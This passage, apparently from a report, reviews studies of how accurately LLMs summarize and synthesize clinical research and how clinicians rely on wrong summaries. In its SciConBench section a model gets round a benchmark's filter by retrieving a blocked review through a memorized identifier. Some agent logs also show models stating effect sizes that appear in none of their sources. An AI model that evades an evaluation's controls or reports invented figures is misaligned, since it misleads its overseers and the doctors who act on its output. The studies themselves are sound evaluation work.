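Nine examples are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that well under 73% of summaries would mislead a doctor. News coverage mostly missed this distinction. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, although the study had measured breadth, not accuracy. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied the comparison with human experts to all 4,900 summaries when it covered only 600, which shows that people broaden findings too.

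The rest of the objection is weaker. The *Journal Watch* writers also had to shorten and interpret papers for busy readers, and they did so without broadening the conclusions much. Abstracts in medicine don't seem to be especially cautious either. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an LLM score how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In *Healthcare*, the medical journal in the set, the claim was strongest in the abstract and weakest in the discussion. This is modest evidence, since all eight journals belong to one publisher and a single model did the scoring, but it suggests that the abstract was a lenient standard for the LLMs to meet, and that a tool which receives only abstracts starts from an overstated claim.

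How much a changed detail matters depends on how the summary is used. A doctor deciding whether to open a paper loses nothing if "was" becomes "is" in the summary. But when a doctor uses the summary to decide what to prescribe, omitting a detail is an error if that detail could change the decision. LLaMA 3.3 called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion covered two specific doses, compared with placebo over 26 weeks of treatment. It also included the drug's lack of effect on body mass index, which a doctor would need to know if they hoped the drug would help a teenager lose weight as well.

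### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced all ten models with newer ones. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI, warns against treating results from older models as facts about LLMs in general, but leaves open whether any particular result would change on a current model. Nobody seems to have repeated the Peters and Chin-Yee test on 2026 models. Grawitch tried their three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the broad claims did not reliably appear. But he used only one article, the Peters and Chin-Yee paper itself, and calls the test anecdotal.

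The nearest thing to a retest measures certainty, which is related to breadth but not the same. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had LLMs rewrite scientific findings and checked whether the new version sounded more or less certain than the original. If *c* is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = *c*(rewritten text) − *c*(original text)

and "certainty distortion" is the share of texts in which δ isn't zero. In practice GPT-5.4-mini compared the two texts, without knowing which was which, and chose the more certain one or neither.

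The larger models rewrote single findings in the style of *The New York Times*:

| Model | Certainty changed | Certainty rose | Certainty fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Newer models still change how firmly a finding is stated, but they don't all err in the same direction. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. Newspaper style probably also encourages bolder wording than a summary for doctors would. When five smaller models worked on 500 whole abstracts, which is closer to ordinary summarizing, they changed the certainty of only 15% to 25% of the findings. Increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by between 3 and 11 to one, depending on the model.

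Readers often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so some of these changes must be slight. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual reader did, but Belem and colleagues validated it only on single sentences.

In their news task, telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original level of certainty cut distortion from 64% to 42%, averaged over the five smaller models. Specific instructions like these therefore seem to work better than asking for accuracy in general, though they still leave many errors. The two studies disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how random an LLM's word choice is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0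 made distortion worse in every model they tried.

Rewriting a text repeatedly can distort it further. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, which are patient records rather than research, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A plain-language version of an AI summary is also a second rewrite, though for scientific findings the effect leveled off after the first.

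Even later models have this problem when they write long reports from many sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that, for every system tested, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, at least 22% of the main claims were materially stronger than the cited evidence.

Researchers haven't settled why this happens. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect it comes from the stage of training in which people rate answers, since raters may reward a confident, widely applicable answer over a hedged one. *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises another possibility. In that study, LLMs rated general scientific statements more highly than laypeople or experts did, and ChatGPT-5, unlike the human respondents, favored such statements for reporting science.

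### Wrong numbers, added claims and missing harms

Simple factual errors are easier to count. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) describe a newsletter of the same name that uses an LLM to summarize new trials for internal medicine specialists. They checked summaries of 96 trial abstracts against the originals. The LLM wrote the first set from the prompt "Summarize this abstract" and the second from a detailed prompt that listed what to include.

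| Item present and correct | Bare prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 44.8% | 85.4% |
| Patient population | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Main outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |

Items that a summary left out counted as wrong, so the low figures on the left probably reflect omissions more than false numbers. Only four summaries contained information that wasn't in the abstract. In a later check of 30 summaries from September and October 2025, one had the wrong number of participants, two had the wrong comparison treatment and one had the wrong main outcome.

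That is a good record for old, cheap models like GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which the newsletter used in turn, and a clinician reviews every summary before it goes out. But naming the wrong comparison treatment is a serious error, because beating a placebo is much easier than beating the best existing drug. Neither check had a separate item for the size of the effect or for side effects, which a prescriber most needs to get right.

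*Faithful by Design* (Williams, July 2026) is a benchmark that covers a wider range of faults. It used 200 completed trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov: 146 on cancer, 34 on mental health and 20 on type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized every trial once each for clinicians, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. Each prompt included the trial's registry record and an instruction to use nothing else. An annotator scored a sample of the summaries on several kinds of fault, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. Unsupported claims had the worst mean score, 1.55, followed by factual accuracy at 2.29. Selective reporting of favorable results scored 2.71 and the handling of statistics 2.73.

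With a mean score of 1.55 and possible scores of 1, 2 and 3, between 45% and about 73% of the scored summaries must have received a 1, meaning they contained a clear unsupported claim even though the prompt had ruled such claims out. The share would be 45% if all the other summaries scored 2, and about 73% if they all scored 3.

These claims may be true and even useful to a patient, as in Williams's example of a sentence that explains how a drug works when the registry record doesn't. But a reader can't tell them apart from what the trial found. The sample was small, at 51 pairs of records and summaries, and only one person scored them, so it's unclear how much the results depended on that person's judgment.

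Williams then tested whether retrieving ten related abstracts and adding them to each prompt would help. A small automatic scorer estimated the probability that each sentence followed from the trial record. The average probability rose by 0.0125, a tiny gain that was statistically significant because there were 1,800 pairs to compare.

The value of that gain to a reader is doubtful. The automatic scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (*r* = −0.058), so they can't show whether retrieval reduced the most common fault. The low automatic scores before retrieval also probably reflect flaws in the scorer more than in the summaries. They averaged between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on the model, which would mean that hardly any sentence followed from the record.

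There is less evidence on how often summaries of trials omit harms. The score of 2.71 for selective reporting implies that at most 29% of the annotated summaries had this fault, but the category covers all unfavorable findings, not only harms. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) describes omissions as the most common failure in summaries of patients' own records. But hospital records are longer and messier than trial reports, so this may not be true of research summaries.

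Clear instructions can reduce omissions. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given the text of surgical trials and strict limits on what it could write, produced abstracts that were more complete than the published ones, including on harms. Similarly, in *Trial Files*, the share of summaries with the correct number of participants nearly doubled once the prompt asked for that number. A doctor who wants to know about side effects should ask for them explicitly and give the LLM the full paper if possible, because an LLM that has only the abstract cannot recover harms the abstract leaves out.

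### Spin in the original abstract

Sometimes the paper itself already contains spin, wording that makes a study's results look better than they are. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when the trial's main result wasn't statistically significant.

One example is a trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the cancer progressed under the two treatments, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The data therefore fit anything from a 26% lower rate of progression to a 14% higher one. The published abstract concluded that the new treatment was "at least as effective" as the old one, while a neutral version of the abstract concluded that it was "not more effective".

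Yun and colleagues used 30 cancer trial abstracts that contained spin, along with neutral versions that other researchers had written for a 2014 study. They asked 22 LLMs to rate from 0 to 10 how likely each treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin. The gap among clinicians and cancer researchers in the 2014 study was 0.71 points, smaller than that of any of the 22 models.

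The two versions differed in content as well as tone. The neutral breast cancer abstract gave death rates, which the original had left out, so some of the 3.38-point difference may be a reasonable response to the added information. But the human experts' ratings of the same pairs changed far less, so the added information can't explain most of the difference.

Most of the models could recognize spin to some extent when asked about it directly. They classified 67% of abstracts correctly on average, where guessing would get 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97%. But even the models that were best at spotting spin had a larger gap in their ratings than the experts did.

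The spin also carried over into the plain-language versions. All 22 models rewrote the abstracts at a fifth-grade reading level, and three of them then rated the treatments from the rewritten versions. The ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No patients took part, and the three raters were models that spin had already been shown to affect, so the effect on human readers could be much smaller.

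A second test used 150 abstracts from orthopedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The average gap fell to 1.99 points, possibly because GPT-4o had written the neutral versions and removed less of the spin than people would have. The gap was in the same direction, so the first result is less likely to be specific to cancer research. The models in both tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

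Yun and colleagues reduced the gap between ratings for the spin and neutral versions in the cancer set from 3.38 to 1.14 points by asking the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment. In one trial of a test for cervical disease, GPT-4o mini's rating fell from 7 to 4 for the version with spin and from 3 to 2 for the neutral version. The same prompt helped less in the second set.

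When an abstract's conclusion contains spin, a summary can repeat it accurately and still mislead. Comparing the two conclusions won't reveal the problem, so the reader has to compare the conclusion with the trial's main result, which in the breast cancer abstract was only a few sentences earlier.

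## How conclusions drawn from many studies go wrong

Accurate summaries of individual trials are not enough to answer a question that several trials address. Someone also has to give the better trials more weight, decide how to interpret conflicting results, and judge how certain the overall result is. This process, called synthesis, can produce a wrong conclusion even when every trial is described accurately.

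### What synthesis adds

A review of cholera vaccines shows what the work involves. Its publisher is Cochrane, an international non-profit whose systematic reviews many doctors regard as the gold standard. Two large trials had compared the vaccine Shanchol with a placebo. After two years, vaccinated people had 0.24 times the placebo group's risk of cholera in one trial and 0.55 times in the other. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, reproduce the reviewers' calculation, which averages the logarithms of the two ratios. Each trial gets the weight

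*w* = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

Here SE is the trial's standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved its result, and τ² is an estimate of how much the vaccine's true effect varies between trials. The logarithms are −1.43 and −0.60, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.15, and τ² is 0.33. The weights are 2.92 and 2.84, so the trials count almost equally. The weighted average is −1.02, giving a risk ratio of 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.81).

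The interval is wide because the two trials had conflicting results. Setting τ² to zero, which assumes that both trials measured exactly the same effect, would give a ratio of 0.32 and an interval of 0.27 to 0.38, which is far too precise for trials that conflict. The summary "the vaccine cuts cholera by 64%" gives the correct average but omits that the reduction could be anywhere from 19% to 84% and that the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

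AI tools usually don't calculate the combined result of the trials. Counting the trials for and against a treatment is easier, but it fails when several small trials each miss statistical significance and together show a clear benefit.

### Same studies, different conclusions

Polzak and colleagues built MedEvidence, a benchmark that tests how well LLMs draw conclusions from studies they are given, without having to find the studies themselves. They took 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 LLMs the studies behind each answer, in full where the license allowed and otherwise as abstracts. A typical question is whether strokes are more, less or equally common after one treatment compared with another. The models had to choose from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data".

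The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Every model got the same 53 questions wrong. Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and usually did worse.

Conflicting studies explain only part of this, because no model reached 60% even on questions with a single study. One such question was whether the stimulant methylphenidate reduces fatigue more than a placebo. The reviewers answered "no difference". DeepSeek V3 answered "lower", on the grounds that fatigue had fallen significantly with the drug but not with the placebo. This is a common statistical mistake. The two falls can be almost the same size, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it, so only a direct comparison of the groups can answer the question.

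In another case, two trials disagreed about whether surgical drains affect the rate of lymphocysts, which are pockets of lymph fluid. The reviewers pooled the trials and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 described the conflict without trying to resolve it and answered "uncertain effect", which counted as wrong.

That marking may be too harsh. Polzak and colleagues coded "no significant difference" as "no difference", but a result can also miss significance because the trials were too small to detect a difference. The choice between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" therefore depends partly on how each review's conclusion was worded, and these are the two answers that the better models most often confused. The 62.4% figure probably understates slightly how well the best models did.

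DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers on 92% of questions when every study supported their answer, and on 41% when none did. Reviewers can reach a conclusion that no single study supports, for instance because they distrust the studies' methods. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks for Polzak and colleagues' view that LLMs lack skepticism toward weak studies, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged which answer each study supported. When it had read each study correctly by itself, it naturally did well on all of them together.

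The results from the second prompt are stronger evidence. It told the models to note each study's design, size and level of evidence before answering, but they still did worst where the evidence was poorest, and DeepSeek V3's overall performance fell by nearly 20%.

Other tests show that LLMs readily accept the evidence they are given, even when it is false. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, which other LLMs scored from 0 to 5. With all the right abstracts, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 3.16, only slightly more than the 2.90 it scored from memory. When the researchers reversed the findings in every abstract, all the models wrote fluent but false conclusions and scored about 1. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in real trial reports with things like mustard gas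 and bowling balls, and nine LLMs mostly reported the "benefits" with confidence.

No real collection of trials is as bad as the mustard gas example, and users usually want an LLM to accept the text they supply. But an LLM that doesn't flag mustard gas is unlikely to flag a subtler problem, such as a trial that lost a third of its patients.

### Stating how certain the result is

The models tested in MedEvidence did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely gave. For example, a trial in English schools compared daily COVID-19 tests with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many test results for staff were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered "no difference". It also used the figures for infections with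 symptoms, although the question covered all infections.

A head teacher who reads "no difference" instead of "uncertain" may reasonably drop isolation without knowing that daily testing could still lead to more infections.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 downloadable language models to grade the evidence behind single medical claims on a four-level scale. The models' grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical program that used the models' internal activity scored 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but it relied mostly on the wording of the claims.

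However, the test was nearly impossible. About 96% of the graded claims came from single trials, and the "correct" grade was the trial's rank on an automated score for risk of bias. Each model received only one sentence, which rarely reveals how well researchers ran a trial, so a doctor would probably have had to guess too. The result is a good reason not to ask an LLM to judge the strength of evidence from a claim alone, but it is much weaker evidence about tools with access to the studies.

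### SciConBench and its scores

A tool has to find the studies as well as combine them. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) describes SciConBench, the largest test of both steps. It contained 9,214 questions in October 2026. An LLM wrote each question from the stated objective of a Cochrane review, and the review's conclusions serve as the reference answer.

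The published review is usually online, so a model with web access could copy its conclusion. Jung and colleagues therefore put a filter between the models and the web. It removes search results from Cochrane's sites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their headings, and anything newer than the review. It also blocks web pages that contain the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. In a hand check of 150 search results and pages, the filter had caught every copy of the reviews, though a few indirect traces, such as news reports, got through. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, retrieved a review from another database using an identifier it had memorized, and the researchers then blocked that route.

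An LLM splits each answer into atomic facts, statements with a single piece of information each. Another LLM, GPT-5.4-mini, acts as the judge and compares them with the review. Suppose that an answer contains *n* facts, of which the review supports *S* and contradicts *C*, and that the answer covers *K* of the *m* facts in the reviewers' conclusions. Then:

- factual precision = (*S* / *n*) × (1 − *C* / *n*)
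- factual recall = *K* / *m*
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an answer has 10 facts, of which the review supports 6, contradicts 1 and doesn't mention 3, its precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, or 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If it covers 4 of the reviewers' 8 facts, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 2 × 0.54 × 0.5 / (0.54 + 0.5), or about 0.52.

The contradiction lowers F1 only a little. If the review had not mentioned that fact, F1 would be about 0.55. Deleting the three unmentioned facts and keeping the false one would raise F1 further, to about 0.60, even though the false one might be the claim that the treatment works.

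Jung and colleagues ran their main test on the 268 reviews that appeared after all the main models' training data ended. They compared three general LLMs with five systems built for searching, including "deep research" agents, which run many searches before they write. The table gives the average F1, and a dash means there was no such test.

| System | No search | Search without the filter | Search with the filter |
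|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Perplexity sonar-deep-research (100 reviews) | – | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| Perplexity sonar-reasoning-pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

With the filter, the best agent scored 0.337, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 from memory alone. The test was too small to detect a difference of less than about 0.037, so searching gave the agent no measurable advantage over GPT-5.1.

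This is probably partly because new reviews often confirm what older papers reported, and an LLM may have learned what those papers reported in training. The results in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) fit this explanation. On questions from systematic reviews, GPT-5 outperformed the much smaller GPT-4o mini by only 2% to 6%, and accuracy was higher for more frequently cited reviews.

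All eight systems did worse with the filter. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the systems' performance without it came from finding the published answer. The filter may also have removed some useful papers, since many legitimate articles mention Cochrane. However, it blocked at most about 7% of the pages that the general LLMs and OpenAI's agents tried to open.

The unfiltered scores are closer to ordinary use when a good review exists, because a doctor's tool has no such filter. The filtered scores are a better guide when there is no review yet or the latest one is out of date, which is also when a doctor has the least to compare the answer with.

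Newer models do somewhat better. In September 2026 the researchers tested seven of them, with the filter, on 185 reviews published since July 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, the highest filtered score in the paper. The other six, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. These scores aren't strictly comparable with 0.337 because they come from different reviews, some of which may have been in the newer models' training data. The SciConBench dashboard now tests new models every month on both a fixed set of reviews and the latest ones, which should make progress easier to measure.

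### Google and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three public tools without a filter. They asked each for a one-paragraph conclusion that discussed the strengths, limits and uncertainty of the evidence.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Answers with at least one contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% |
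| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence was clearly the best of the three, and it slightly outscored o3-deep-research without the filter. But it left out nearly half of the reviewers' conclusions, even though the reviews were online.

The high percentages in the last column depend heavily on the length of the answers. OpenEvidence's answers contained nearly 30 facts on average, and the review contradicted 3.0% of them. It contradicted 5.5% of the facts from Google AI Overview, whose answers contained about 17 facts, and 6.2% of those from AI Mode. A single fact from OpenEvidence is therefore about half as likely to contradict the review as one from Google, although the share of answers with a contradiction is nearly the same.

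Most sentences agree with the review, but a doctor who acts on a whole paragraph has about an even chance of reading something that conflicts with it.

### What the answers got wrong

To find out why the scores were low, Jung and colleagues read 30 of the conclusions. Some reversed the direction of an effect. Others misjudged the certainty of the evidence or merged separate outcomes into one broad claim.

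The clearest example concerns the DASH diet, an eating plan for lowering blood pressure. Gemini 3 Pro called it "a powerful intervention" against cardiovascular disease and cited "high-quality evidence". According to the Cochrane review, the evidence on heart attacks, strokes and deaths is inconclusive and of low to very low certainty. A patient who relied on Gemini's summary might see the diet as a substitute for medication.

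Their example of a reversed effect, surgery after bleeding in the brain, is less convincing. The review concluded that removing the clot may improve recovery and reduce deaths. The o3-deep-research agent wrote that large trials had found no significant improvement with early open surgery. Both statements can be true, because open surgery is only one way to remove a clot. The agent's answer would still mislead a family considering a less invasive operation, because it leaves out the evidence for the alternatives.

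The researchers also reviewed 20 logs, which record what a model searched for, read and wrote. They found errors in synthesis in 18 and errors in the search or choice of sources in 6. In some cases the model had the Cochrane review, with its conclusion of "very uncertain", and still wrote that the treatment worked. In others it gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of its sources. The search errors included choosing older studies over newer and better ones, and using studies of the wrong patients or treatments.

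Twenty logs are too few to give exact rates, and the comparison probably understates search failures, because a log shows an invented number but not a trial the model never found. Even so, better search alone wouldn't fix these answers, since some of them overstated certainty even when the model had found the right review.

Almost every system also did worse on reviews of treatments, which made up 89% of the test set, than on other reviews. Jung and colleagues suggest that treatment reviews are harder because they require combining effect sizes from several trials. Physicians ask OpenEvidence about treatment more often than about any other topic.

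### How much a low score means

SciConBench compares each answer with one review, so a true statement lowers the answer's precision if the review doesn't support it. Examples include a drug's usual dose, when the review doesn't mention doses, and a finding from a trial that the reviewers excluded. The review didn't support 37.2% of OpenEvidence's facts, but some of those were surely correct and useful.

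The automated judge also reads only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it counts a fact that appears only in the full text as unsupported. In one case, two doctors accepted a statement that antibiotics don't shorten symptoms in children with upper respiratory infections, but the judge rejected it because the abstract used the terms "common cold" and "acute purulent rhinitis" instead.

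"Contradicted" also covers a broad range of errors, from overgeneralizing by leaving out an age limit to claiming the opposite of what a treatment does.

Even doctors found the labels hard to apply. Two of them independently judged 129 facts from AI answers against the full reviews and agreed on 69%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was a moderate 0.519. They agreed more closely on whether an answer covered the reviewers' points (kappa 0.658). The judge agreed with each doctor about as well as the doctors agreed with each other. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing systems over thousands of facts, but it's a weak basis for rejecting any one answer.

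The share of answers with a contradiction is especially sensitive to such errors. If the judge wrongly marked just 2% of facts as contradicted, an answer with 28 facts would have about a 43% chance (1 − 0.98²⁸) of at least one false alarm. An overcount on that scale seems unlikely, though. After a third doctor settled the disagreements, 19 of the 129 facts (15%) counted as contradicted, well above the 3% to 8% that the judge found across the systems. Unless the doctors happened to get unusually bad answers, the contradictions are mostly real.

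When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as answers, the F1 score was 0.95, so an answer that closely matches the review loses little in scoring. This figure doesn't show how well a person would do, because no doctor answered the questions with the same tools and the same request for a single paragraph. A doctor's answer under those conditions would surely score well below 0.95.

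### Ten headache specialists

In 2023 Tang and colleagues had clinical experts rate two LLMs' summaries of evidence from 53 systematic reviews for accuracy, completeness and possible harm. This and similar early studies didn't compare the models with practicing specialists, so we can't tell from them how AI summaries compare with what doctors write themselves.

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by specialists with summaries written by LLMs. Alejandro Lozano, its joint first author, also helped lead the work on MedEvidence. Ten specialists in the United States and Canada each wrote a summary of 200 to 300 words on one question, such as the treatment options for cluster headache. Three LLMs (a version of Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) answered the same ten questions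 using abstracts they retrieved from PubMed. Each specialist then rated all four summaries for five questions they hadn't written about, without knowing who or what had written them, for a total of 200 assessments.

For the first three scores in the table, raters started from 10 and took off a point for each flaw. They rated usefulness directly.

| Average score (out of 10) | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Specialists vs. Sonnet |
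|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 | *p* = 0.947 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 | *p* = 0.130 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 | *p* = 1.0 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 | *p* = 0.057 |

Sonnet didn't differ significantly from the specialists on any of the four scores, but GPT-4o did significantly worse on all of them. Sonnet lost the fewest points for invented content, while the specialists lost the fewest for misinterpreting the literature.

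Yet the raters chose the specialist's summary as their favorite of the four in 26 of 50 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. They liked text that interpreted the evidence for a clinician instead of listing findings, and details such as doses and contraindications. One rater correctly identified the specialist's summary but thought GPT-4o's was perhaps more useful because it gave dose ranges.

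The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that Sonnet was as good as the specialist. The 0.8-point gap in usefulness narrowly missed significance, and with ten questions the study could easily have missed a real difference. But the raters correctly guessed which summary was the specialist's 64% of the time, so some of their preference for the specialist's summaries may reflect loyalty to human authors. The AI summaries date from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

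### Why both results can be right

The same text could earn a high score for correctness, such as 9.12 out of 10, and a low F1, such as one below 0.5. Imagine an answer with 30 facts. The matching Cochrane review supports 18 of them, contradicts 1 and doesn't mention 11, and the answer covers half of the reviewers' points. A headache specialist who takes off a point for the one error gives it 9 out of 10 for correctness. On SciConBench, its precision is 0.6 × 29/30 = 0.58 and its F1 is about 0.54, close to OpenEvidence's average.

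The tasks also differ between studies. A question about the treatment options for cluster headache needs a survey of the field, and many different selections of facts can make a good answer. A Cochrane question usually concerns one treatment, one comparison and a few outcomes, so the size of the effect and its certainty matter most.

The ratings also depend on what the raters knew. Headache specialists would notice a wrong dose at once, but they would be less likely to notice that a summary had called weak evidence strong unless they knew the trials behind the claim, and the study didn't ask them to redo the reviews. The specialists' own summaries might also score poorly on SciConBench, since they include clinical judgment and practical advice that no review contains.

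A good AI overview can therefore be nearly as useful to a doctor as a colleague's, but it is still unreliable on whether a particular treatment works and how certain that is. For those questions, the doctor is better off reading the effect size and certainty rating in the Cochrane review, if there is one.

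## How clinicians come to rely on a wrong summary

A wrong summary does no harm until someone acts on it. For that to happen, a clinician must find it plausible and either skip the source or read it without noticing the error.

### From the screen to the patient

The hypothetical heart drug prevented heart attacks and strokes in people over 65 but also caused serious bleeding. A family doctor looks it up between appointments because her next patient, who is 50, has asked about it. She reads in an AI summary that the drug cuts heart attacks and strokes by 25% and is well tolerated. This seems plausible because other preventive drugs have effects of about that size, and the summary cites a large trial in a journal she trusts. She may skip the trial, or she may open the abstract, see the same 25% and close it. Either way, she writes the prescription, although the drug may well do a 50-year-old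 patient more harm than good.

A wrong summary can also lead a doctor to withhold a drug that would have helped, or to reassure a pregnant woman about a medicine she should stop. These errors are harder to catch than prescribing errors. Pharmacists see prescriptions, and their software flags many unusual doses and dangerous combinations, but there is no similar check on a doctor's decision not to prescribe a drug or on what the doctor tells a patient.

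AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician the "final filter" for AI output. It adds that this depends on people reviewing the output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

### Why the error is hard to see

People who write about a subject they don't understand usually give themselves away with a vague phrase or a misused term. An LLM doesn't give readers that clue, because it writes its wrong sentences in the same assured, professional style as its right ones. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist who studied AI-drafted replies to patients, says in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". A genuine citation makes a wrong sentence even more reassuring.

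Time pressure also discourages checking. One physician told the University of Washington that most doctors have "zero time" and want something they can read quickly. Asking the tool to justify its answer is quick but doesn't help much. Ashoo points out that the model generates the explanation too, so it may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

Background knowledge is the best protection against a wrong summary, but doctors often lack it when they ask, since at least a third of their questions to OpenEvidence fall outside their own field. A rheumatologist knows that patients take methotrexate for arthritis once a week and that taking it daily can kill them. She would notice the error if a summary said "daily", but a surgeon looking after the same patient might miss it.

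Local knowledge matters in the same way. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation of AI advice on individual patients in African primary care, describes answers that treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi. The city is about 1,800 meters above sea level, so clinicians there expect lower readings than textbooks give.

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because they give the reader no statement to question. If a summary of the heart drug leaves out the bleeding it causes, a doctor reading the summary will notice only if she already knows about that risk. Otherwise, she may learn of it by opening the cited trial. But if the tool left out a whole trial, she has no citation to follow.

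Sensible Medicine suggests that if a doctor knows a question is contested, an unhedged answer probably means that the search missed the debate. This is good advice for a cardiologist asking about stents, but it is of little use to a doctor who doesn't know that there is a debate.

Newer products that connect to patients' records may make it even harder to notice that nobody has checked whether the research applies to the patient. An answer that mentions the patient's age and kidney function looks as though somebody has checked. On December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence announced a free version of such a product for any US practice, according to *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026). The announcement included no data on accuracy.

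### A trial with planted errors

Three recent studies measured how clinicians deal with wrong AI output. None used summaries of published research, so their results apply only partly to such summaries.

The most rigorous study was *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions alongside conventional references. Half saw the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

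*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one case. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which nerve signals fail to reach the muscles properly. The altered suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal, and cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received.

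Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Average score | Accurate suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
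| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

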